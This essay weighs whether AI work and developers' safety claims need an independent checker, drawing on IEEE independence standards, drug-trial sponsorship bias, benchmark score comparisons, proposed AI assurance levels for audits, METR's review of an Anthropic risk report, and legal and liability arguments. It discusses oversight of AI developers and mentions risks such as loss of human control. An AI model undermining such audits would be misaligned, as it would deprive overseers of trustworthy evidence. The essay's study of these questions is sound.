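# Independent Evaluation of AI Outputs: A Requirement or One Option Among Several

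## What counts as an independent check

Independent evaluation is a check on work by a party other than the one that produced it. In self-assessment, the producer does the checking, as when a company tests its own product or an AI model rereads its own answer. Courts and accountants worried about self-assessment long before computers existed. The problem arises again with AI because AI systems now produce a great deal of work that somebody has to accept or reject, and because the companies that build them also test them and report on their safety.

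Some writers on AI hold that a separate checker is a requirement. Others treat it as one form of assurance among several. Assurance here means any arrangement that gives people grounds to rely on a claim, such as an audit, an insurance policy or a mathematical proof. A third group would make the requirement stricter as the stakes rise.

Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, to write a program that adds sales tax to invoices. The tax rules require rounding once, on the total, but the program rounds on every line, so some invoices are wrong by a cent or two. The agent also writes tests for the program, and the program passes them all because they are based on the same misreading of the rule. Exposing the fault requires another check, which could come from an accountant with a calculator, a second program or another model, and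 it is not obvious which of these would count as independent.

### What gets checked, and by whom

The invoice program is a single output, so a checker can run the code and compare the results with invoices worked out by hand. Checking the model that wrote the program is a bigger job because it covers behaviour across many tasks, most of which nobody has tried yet. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey of assessment practices for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), identifies two weaknesses in such tests. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's outputs a good deal, and testers have few guarantees against contamination, the presence of test questions in the model's training data.

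A developer's safety claims are another object to check. When a company says that it tested a model for dangerous abilities and that its safeguards work, a checker can verify only part of this by running the model. The checker also needs records, internal documents and people to interview. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers checks on this scale, in which third parties assess safety and security practices at leading AI companies. A verdict on one of these objects does not carry over to the others. A good model can write a faulty invoice program, and a company can honestly describe a model that is unsuitable for invoices.

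Several parties could check the invoice program. The closest to the model that wrote the code is a fresh copy of that model, started without the record of the session in which the first copy wrote it. A different model or another team within the company could also check it. More distant candidates are an outside firm that sells testing or audits, an insurer that must pay if the program fails, and a government body with legal powers to inspect. Which checker is suitable depends on what needs checking. A ministry won't review a small firm's invoice code, and a fresh copy of a model is poorly placed to find out whether the company that trained it kept its promises. When the checker is a model, it also matters who runs it, because the check is still the developer's own if the developer writes the model's instructions and decides which verdicts to keep.

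Auditors classify reviewers by their relation to the party under review. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own products or practices. In a second-party assessment, the reviewer has a contract with the company. A third-party reviewer has a more distant relation to the company and, in the clearest cases, no tie to it. Bogen uses these terms but warns that the line between second and third party is blurred, and that independence varies within each class. The developers who manage their own risks, the compliance team that oversees them, and the in-house auditors who review both are all first parties, though their incentives differ.

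Two audits of hiring software show that reviews with the same label can differ greatly in how much they disclose. HireVue, which sells software for scoring video interviews, retained the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue published the audit, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and ORCAA's report did not make clear how far HireVue had influenced the account of the findings. Another hiring company, pymetrics, paid academic researchers through a grant to their university before they delivered results. The researchers made the contract, the audit protocol and the budget public. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information. Both reviewers had a financial relationship with the company they reviewed, and other scholars criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest. But because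 its terms were public, readers have much better grounds for judging how far to trust it.

### Four kinds of independence

Software engineers use the more exact terms verification and validation, and for critical systems they often bring in a separate team to do both. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. For the invoice program, verification would mean comparing the code with the firm's written instructions, and validation would mean checking whether the firm can lawfully send the invoices.

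IEEE (2005), an association of engineers, defined three kinds of independence for such teams in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Where they have to share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, they test it for faults that could mask faults in the software.
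- Managerial independence puts the check in a separate organisation. That organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and it reports its findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval.
- Financial independence puts the checkers' budget outside the developers' control, so that nobody on the project can starve an awkward investigation of money.

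The current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025) covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook page on independent verification, uses the same three kinds.

A checker can be independent in one way but not in another. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director, not to the program. It was not financially independent, because part of the money for its checking came from the Shuttle program's own office. A program manager who could not give the safety office orders might still have cut its funding.

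IEEE described five common arrangements and graded each of them on all three kinds.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, typically another supplier | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A team that reports to the contractor in charge of the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
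| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer who sit in on the development team's own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Experts have disagreed about these grades. The National Research Council judged the modified arrangement weaker than IEEE later did. In the council's view, the arrangement reduces technical as well as managerial independence, because the same office directs and funds both the checkers and the developers.

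A check can earn a rigorous grade in all three columns and still lack independence of error, which requires the checker's mistakes to fall on different cases from the producer's. Suppose the small firm had bought its invoice program from a contractor whose AI agent wrote it, and then checked the code with a fresh copy of the same model. The firm does not answer to the contractor or take its money, and the fresh copy did not help write the code. Yet the copy may well accept rounding on every line, for whatever reason the first copy did.

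Suppose that the producer gets 10 programs in 100 wrong, that the checker would also get 10 wrong if it wrote the same 100, and that the checker passes a faulty program whenever it would have made the mistake itself. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both err on a given program is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so about one of the 10 faulty programs gets through. If both err on exactly the same programs, all 10 get through. Real checkers fall somewhere between those figures because their errors are correlated with the producer's, meaning that they coincide more often than they would by chance.

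IEEE came close to naming this fourth kind, independence of error. It objected to internal checkers partly because they may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers. In its advice on reused software, it suggested building a second version of a program and comparing the results. It noted that an error in one version can mask a similar error in the other, but thought this unlikely when the two come from independent sources. Independence of error is harder to establish in practice because somebody has to compare the mistakes, whereas an outsider can establish the other three kinds by reading contracts, budgets and organisation charts.

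### Scope and independence together

The CDT survey distinguishes between an assessment's independence and its scope, a distinction the engineering standard lacks. Bogen divides scope into four levels. An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, for instance by letting a varied group of people try to make a system misbehave. A structured assessment works through a set list of harms. A focused assessment studies one harm using several methods, and a specific assessment measures the system against a defined benchmark, metric or requirement.

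The same scheme grades independence as low, moderate or high, depending largely on who controls the review. Bogen asks who chooses the systems and questions to examine, who decides what becomes public, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the company or others like it. Low independence covers a company's assessment of itself. Moderate independence covers reviewers who have little interest in the result but face some limits on what they may examine or publish. Bogen put the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in this grade because the terms were secret and looked collaborative, even though a government body might seem fully independent. High independence covers journalists, academics and advocacy groups who investigate without the company's permission, and some reviewers whom a court or regulator imposes.

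An evaluation's independence and specificity can vary separately to some extent. As Bogen explained in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), a talk on the survey, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit of one bias metric. This audit is highly specific and has medium to high independence. It allows comparison between companies but is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. When a developer lets its own staff attack a model before release, the evaluation has low independence and a very broad scope, and it happens early enough for the developer to fix the problems they find.

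Independent evaluators usually have less access than a company's own testers, who can see unreleased systems and internal documents and consult the colleagues who built the systems. But those testers may need permission to pursue a question or share an answer, and Bogen cites research in which companies often failed to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Outsiders can publish what they like, but often they can test only the public version, after any harm has begun. Output tests may also mislead them, because a system can pass a statistical test for bias and still rely on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal.

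### Older rules and three meanings of "necessary"

The principle behind all this is much older than software. Roman law already held that nobody should decide their own case, and the best-known English application concerns a medical licence. Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, practised in London without leave from the College of Physicians. The College's censors, the officers who policed the profession, fined Bonham and then had the doctor jailed. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. Coke, in *Dr. Bonham's Case*, the judgment of 1610, gave among the reasons that the censors could not be judges, ministers and parties at once: they passed sentence, issued the summons and stood to take half of the fine. That objection holds whether or not the censors were right about Bonham's medicine. (Legal scholars have since disputed how far the maxim reaches.)

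Accountants developed a similar rule in response to fraud. In a bank, one employee typically enters a payment and another approves it. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the current rule for federal agencies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) says managers should consider having different people authorise transactions, hold the money or goods, and keep the accounts. GAO concedes that separating these duties cannot stop two employees who collude. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, managers must design other controls to reduce the risk.

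Coke and GAO both treat separation as necessary, but in different senses. In Coke's strict sense, no check counts without separation. A judge who takes a share of the fine has no standing to judge, even if the verdict is correct.

GAO treats separation as the default, and anyone who departs from it needs a reason and a substitute. NASA takes a similar approach to independent verification for its most important projects. A project that meets the criteria but does not receive agency funding for the check must pay for it from its own budget or obtain a formal waiver.

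Independence also has an economic meaning, in which people separate the checker from the developer when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. IEEE accepted internal checkers where the staff's knowledge of the system is worth more than an outsider's objectivity. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived. In the CDT talk, Bogen similarly calls for more investment in truly independent audits where they matter most, but denies that every assessment needs a wholly disinterested third party.

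Writers on AI seldom say which meaning they intend. One example is *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. NTIA held that independent evaluations have proved necessary in other fields and that self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient. It also called both independent evaluations and self-assessments important, and judged internal evaluations more mature at the time. Calling self-assessments important rules out the strict meaning, under which they would count for nothing. NTIA did not make clear whether it wanted independent evaluation to be the default or wanted the decision to rest on costs and benefits.

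Part of the disagreement over AI is about what "requirement" means. People who call a separate checker a requirement may mean this strictly or only as a default. Those who list it as one form of assurance among several reject the strict meaning and tend to argue from costs. Those who tie it to the stakes want a firm rule for dangerous systems and a calculation for the rest. Evidence can therefore count against one version of a position but not another. If a company's own testers find a serious fault before release, that counts against the strict requirement, but someone who holds the default can accept the finding and still ask why nobody else looked.

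## The case that the checker must be separate

People who call for a separate checker usually reason from the position of the producer. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Producers gain from a favourable verdict on their own work.
2. Producers share the assumptions behind their own mistakes, so they tend to miss them.
3. Outsiders cannot tell an honest self-assessment from a flattering one.
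4. Therefore only a separate check can justify outsiders in relying on the work.

The case for a separate checker combines two arguments. The bias argument is that producers stand to gain from a favourable assessment and have blind spots about their own work. If this is right, self-assessments will be wrong more often than other checks and will err in the producer's favour, which researchers can test by comparing the two. The credibility argument applies even to a producer who is honest and makes no mistakes, because readers cannot tell that they are dealing with such a producer.

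Suppose that 100 developers each release a model and that 20 of the models are dangerous. Half of the developers, including 10 with dangerous models, report whatever they find. The other half always report that their model is safe. Readers then see 90 reports of safety, 10 of which are false. A favourable report therefore raises the chance that a model is safe only from 80% to about 89%. However good its testing was, an honest developer with a safe model gets the same 89% as a developer that would have reported safety regardless. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the commercial result, which is that careful developers bear the cost of safety work while less careful ones make similar claims more cheaply.

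Researchers have tested whether AI models favour their own answers, but the record of organisations judging their own products is much longer.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by a network that pools medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean 63 or 64 in 100 sponsored ones did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. For harms, the ratio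 was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The bias was also hard to see. Medical reviewers check trials for standard weaknesses, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on these points, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Yet their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (ratio 0.83). A doctor using the usual checklist would have found little difference between sponsored and independent trials, which supports the premise that outsiders cannot detect the bias.

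Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that a psychiatric drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. The study compared trials of exactly the same pairs of drugs under different funders, to account for the possibility that companies simply sponsor trials of better drugs. In one example reported by ScienceBlog, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials is a tiny sample, though the full analysis began with 509 published trials.

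Observable differences between the trials did not explain the gap, but Oostrom found that publication bias, in which favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, was important. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers put a trial on record before running it, may overcome this problem. If so, some of the bias in self-assessment can be removed while the producer still runs the test.

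### Developers' scores and independent scores

The nearest equivalent in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone with access to a model can use to score it. If developers overstate their models' performance, their published scores should be higher than those outsiders get.

Epoch AI, a research group, made this comparison for eight leading models released up to 2025, one from each developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Seven of the eight developers had published their own scores, and none of these differed significantly from Epoch AI's. The group concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. However, Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points, so a developer could have added three points to its score without detection. Six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap across all seven was about 1.1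 points, roughly the size of its own standard error, so chance could explain it.

*How We Built This*, the methodology page for the study *Close, But How Close?*, describes a larger comparison that found even less over-reporting. It matched developers' scores with independent ones up to March 2026, and the developers' scores were about 0.2 percentage points higher on average. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores to use. The page lists 27 problems with the method, and the comparison could not detect developers who had trained a model on the test questions.

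The simple prediction of the bias argument therefore does badly on well-known tests that others can rerun, possibly because developers expect others to rerun them. But most results are not rerun by anyone else. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Scores from different organisations for the same measure differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases they could compare. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download, found a third-party evaluation in only eight.

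A gap between two scores doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test, obtained with different testing software. Epoch AI once measured a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude at 55% on GPQA Diamond, compared with an announced 65%, and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. To tell whether a given gap comes from cheating or from the way the test was run, a reader needs the settings. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings of a model and a test that both the developer and an outsider had scored. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

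A company can also flatter its results before anyone computes a score, by choosing what to run. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks. One of the Llama 4 models was among the eight in Epoch AI's comparison, and its gap of 2.8 points was the largest but well within the noise. Rerunning one benchmark reveals little about how a company picked the models it used for the others.

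The tested model may also differ from the one that customers get. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* cites the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 before release and said that every version OpenAI later released was smaller than the one it had tested.

Developers can make such choices without bad intent. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) varied the wording of the instructions given to embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the published score was above the median across those wordings. A developer may simply have reported results with the wording that had worked best during development.

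### Why publishing more may not be enough

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, argues that if outsiders cannot see enough, developers cannot fully solve the problem by publishing more. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full account of a model's safeguards would help people break them. Much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it. Public reports also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A company may also run its riskiest models only internally, where people testing the public product cannot examine them. The paper proposes an auditor who reads the secret material under a duty of confidence and publishes a conclusion.

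The main support for requiring a separate checker comes from other industries. Financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts, and product-testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories certify goods for companies that choose to pay. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns.

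These cases show that outsiders can handle industrial secrets. They are weaker evidence that outside auditors catch more than insiders do, because a list of disasters leaves out the self-certified products that caused no harm. Outside auditors also failed at Enron and at the German payments company Wirecard, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also has some evidence from AI. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Several contributors work for organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, that already assess AI models and would gain from a rule requiring audits.

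An audit can be thorough about one system and still mislead people about the company. A developer's best-known chatbot may have excellent safeguards while staff or a special customer use a less guarded version. The paper therefore proposes that auditors examine the whole company. It also proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence given | Rough cost |
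|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a little non-public information | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company's own statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing records; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | Enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
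| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years | Conclusion very likely true; most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Enough to catch deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company | Several million dollars a year |

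Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are rough guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was already achievable and that the two highest levels would need further research.

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so readers of the audit still rely partly on the company. At full strength, the credibility argument requires one of the upper two levels, which would remove most of that reliance but which nobody could carry out when the paper appeared. The lower levels need a more modest defence, which is that their auditors find things readers could not have found for themselves.

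### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One such check, by METR, is unusually well documented. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts its review of an earlier Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's February 2026 claim that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that an AI able to do research unaided could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI.

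Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 could not do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 30%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer and the survey would have looked unanimous.

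Five of the 16 did not choose it at first. Anthropic asked those whose answers implied more risk to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

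One of the five never answered the question directly. After the follow-up, the other 15 participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. Anthropic's report nevertheless stated that none of the participants believed the model met it.

METR also criticized the survey's wording. The introduction told staff that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a level of danger, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, like the small sample and the follow-up messages. It was more concerned that the answer options were coarse and that, in its experience, people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. It also found a gap in the reasoning, because a model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating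 research.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this view on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

That result is awkward for the bias argument, since the self-assessment reached the correct answer. But most of the flaws METR listed in the survey's design and reporting favoured a finding of low risk, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. The case supports the credibility argument more strongly. Anthropic had already published that five people first answered differently, but the missing fifth answer and the list of survey questions came out only in private correspondence with METR.

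The terms of the review limit how far readers can rely on it. METR started on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document, which they discussed in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one on the report as it stood and one that assumed corrections Anthropic was expected to make. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information and METR to disclose any removals, but Anthropic removed nothing.

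Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, so METR lacked managerial independence. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which partly offset the veto because people might have noticed if none appeared. But a veto matters most when the findings are bad, and readers can infer little about how Anthropic would treat a harsh review from its decision not to veto a fairly favorable one. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

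### A developer's proposal for compulsory evaluation

In June 2026, a month after METR published its findings, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments make such reviews compulsory. "Self-assessment is not enough," the company wrote. The rule would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would still assess their own models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research. They would also have to start regularly bringing in at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

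The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. It should generally be free to publish what it likes, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as it protects confidential information. METR did not have this freedom under its own terms.

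Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer, whose reviewers are free of major conflicts of interest. This definition is minimal, since the developer would still hire the evaluator, and it does not settle whether a large fee, or the hope of another one, counts as a financial interest. Anthropic addresses this with separate safeguards. Evaluators would certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding and shareholdings. Their funding could come from government or from a fund pooled across the industry. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, a public agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The framework also asks governments to build the capacity to do evaluations themselves, which could eventually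 replace private evaluators.

Most of these safeguards are options, and Anthropic, which wrote them, is a company the law would regulate. Asking for a duty that would bind Anthropic itself gives the proposal some credibility. But a company that already arranges outside reviews has less to lose from a compulsory rule than a rival that doesn't, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in how a law defines independence. Readers have the same reason to be careful as with any company's account of how it should be overseen.

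Anthropic and *Frontier AI Auditing* would both keep self-assessment, and both have the outside checker work largely from the developer's own evidence. This is consistent with making a separate checker the default, but not with making it a strict requirement.

### Would a separate team inside the company do?

These premises support using a checker who did not produce the work. Campaigners for separate checks usually go further and conclude that the checker must come from outside the company. But a developer could use internal auditors who took no part in building the model, report to the board, control their own budget and receive no bonus when the product ships. These auditors would have less to gain from a favourable verdict, share fewer of the builders' assumptions and have far better access than most outsiders. If bias is the only problem, such a team might reduce it enough.

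The evidence from medicine gives this objection some support. Cochrane counted a study as sponsored whether the company ran it or paid others to run it, and the bias appeared across that whole group. Hiring an outsider therefore doesn't remove the bias if the outsider depends on the company's money. Oostrom's finding on pre-registration also supports the objection. If Anthropic had published its survey questions and its rules for follow-up before asking anyone, readers could have seen the faults for themselves, and the staff running the survey would have had a reason to fix them first.

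In a footnote to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grant that internal auditors have some independence from product teams but judge it too little to provide credible assurance on its own. The body of the paper gives two reasons. Companies under pressure to release a model may push safety staff to narrow their questions or approve the model early, and members of a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. A sceptic could answer that good management can reduce both problems. The point about credibility is harder to answer, because people outside the company cannot see whether its auditors are really independent of its product teams.

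Anthropic has used both internal and external reviewers. It released an internal review and a METR review with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered its models as of summer 2025. For the February 2026 report, it gave METR an internal review as part of the private materials. The misstatement about the survey was still in that report in late April. The internal reviewers may have missed it, or they may have objected and been overruled. The public can't find out which, and a company with excellent internal reviewers would look much the same from outside.

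This reply does not show that the checker must be an outsider. A company could publish its internal auditors' full findings, their budget and the rules that protect them from dismissal, and readers might trust them more than an outside firm working under a secret contract. A checker's independence depends on who can stop the work, who pays for it and who gets to see the result. An employer normally controls all three, so requiring an outside checker is a sensible default. An internal team that wanted an exception would have to show outsiders that its employer had given up that control.

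Drawing the line there still leaves open who starts an outside check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a post on the company's August report, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

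## The case that a separate checker is one form of assurance among several

A separate checker must first learn what the insiders already know, which delays the work, and someone has to pay for the check. People who treat a separate checker as one form of assurance among several think that the effort, delay and expense are often too great, and that other arrangements can give outsiders good enough grounds to rely on a product or a claim. The most developed argument of this kind comes from constitutional law.

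### Impartiality as one good among others

The US Supreme Court has called the maxim that Coke applied to the College of Physicians "a mainstay of our system of government". Vermeule (2012), a professor at Harvard Law School, called it a misleading half-truth in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*. He pointed out that American public law often lets people judge their own case. In many states, legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own pay. A federal judge accused of bias is the first to rule on the accusation. Federal judges have decided lawsuits over the pay of all federal judges, including their own. Many agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then decide the cases.

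Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. A legislature that decides whether its own laws are constitutional is judging its own power, but so is a court that has the last word on what the constitution allows. Moving the decision from one to the other changes who has the conflict but doesn't remove it.

Even when an impartial judge is available, hiring one may be too expensive. In local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines until the last rounds because referees are expensive. Each player judges the shots that land on their own side of the net, so each has a reason to be fair while the other can retaliate. Vermeule notes that this restraint weakens late in the match, when there is little time left to retaliate.

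Impartial judges can also lack expertise, since the people with a stake in a decision often know the most about it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a state board investigated doctors for misconduct, brought the charges and judged them, much as the College's censors had done with Bonham. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, reasoning that a ban on combining these tasks would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

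A third drawback of a separate checker is that it can gain control over the body it checks. When the framers of the US Constitution debated legislators' pay in 1787, James Madison thought it indecent for Congress to set its own. But he also opposed letting the states set it, which could then have controlled Congress through its wages. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The convention let Congress set its own pay by law, partly because voters would notice if members were greedy.

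Edmund Randolph wanted to stop presidents from pardoning treason, because the traitors might be acting for the president. The Constitutional Convention rejected his proposal. Hamilton later defended that decision, arguing that a prompt offer of pardon can end a rebellion, while a legislature may take too long to meet.

An AI developer could raise all these objections to outside evaluation. Outside evaluators are scarce and expensive, and they know the model less well than its builders do. Waiting for them may delay an urgent repair. An evaluator that could block a release might also misuse that power over the company.

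Vermeule advises adding precautions against bias until the burden of the next one would outweigh its benefit. A critic who objects that an arrangement makes someone a judge in their own case must also show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm. Rule-makers should also consider what Vermeule calls substitute protections, which limit the damage from a biased decision without giving the decision to someone else. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a majority to expel its opponents. A president who abuses the pardon power can still be impeached.

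*Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a post on the legal blog Take Care, applies the maxim to President Trump's dismissal of FBI director James Comey. Vermeule had observed that even an innocent president might dismiss an official who would not drop an investigation. The post agrees, but argues that such a dismissal would still be wrong. People who judge their own case may make mistakes or become corrupt, and others will find the verdict hard to believe even if it is correct. This last point is the credibility argument for a separate checker, and the drawbacks Vermeule lists do not rebut it. Expertise and speed are reasons to think that a developer might judge its own model well, but they don't help anyone outside the company find out whether it has.

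Weighing costs against benefits also requires some estimate of the bias, which is hard to get in a single case. The Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* describes a US Supreme Court decision that depended on this difficulty. As a district attorney, Ronald Castille approved a request to seek the death penalty for Terrance Williams. Decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he refused to step aside from the case and joined the decision to reinstate the sentence. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that he should not have taken part. His vote had not been decisive, but nobody could establish how far he had influenced the other judges. The Court therefore acted on the risk of bias without trying to measure its effect. People outside an AI company face a similar difficulty, and if they let the developer weigh the costs and benefits, it will again be judging its own case.

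Vermeule's argument is persuasive against the strict requirement but much less so as a defence of self-assessment on its own.

Most of the people and institutions that judge themselves in the essay face some other restraint, such as voters, a rival branch of government or an opponent across the net. An AI developer that checks its own work would need one too, and the main candidates are liability, insurance, disclosure and internal review.

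### Liability

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. A developer that expects to pay for faults has its own reason to look for them, so the law does not need to specify how it checks its model. The developer can hire an evaluator, or use its own staff if they find more faults for the same money. If a contractor sold the small firm its faulty invoice program, the contractor would owe the firm a refund, but errors of a cent or two would hardly justify an outside audit.

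Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that decide whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better:

- If companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- If a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, liability deters it too little.
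- If victims might never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source, liability again deters too little.
- Administrative costs tend to favour liability, because courts act only after a harm, while inspectors also have to visit companies that would never have caused one.

Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator, and they can pay for ordinary faults, but a catastrophe could cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses harms that exceed the assets of whoever causes them. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives that person no reason to be careful. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, and *L* is the harm. Under strict liability,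 a risk-neutral person whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* instead minimises *x + p(x)y*, and so takes too little care.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $0.5 billion would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. Whether the developer buys it depends on the developer's assets and the legal rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means buying the safeguard.

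| Developer's assets | Legal rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Strict liability | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| $30 billion | Strict liability | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| $30 billion | Negligence | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
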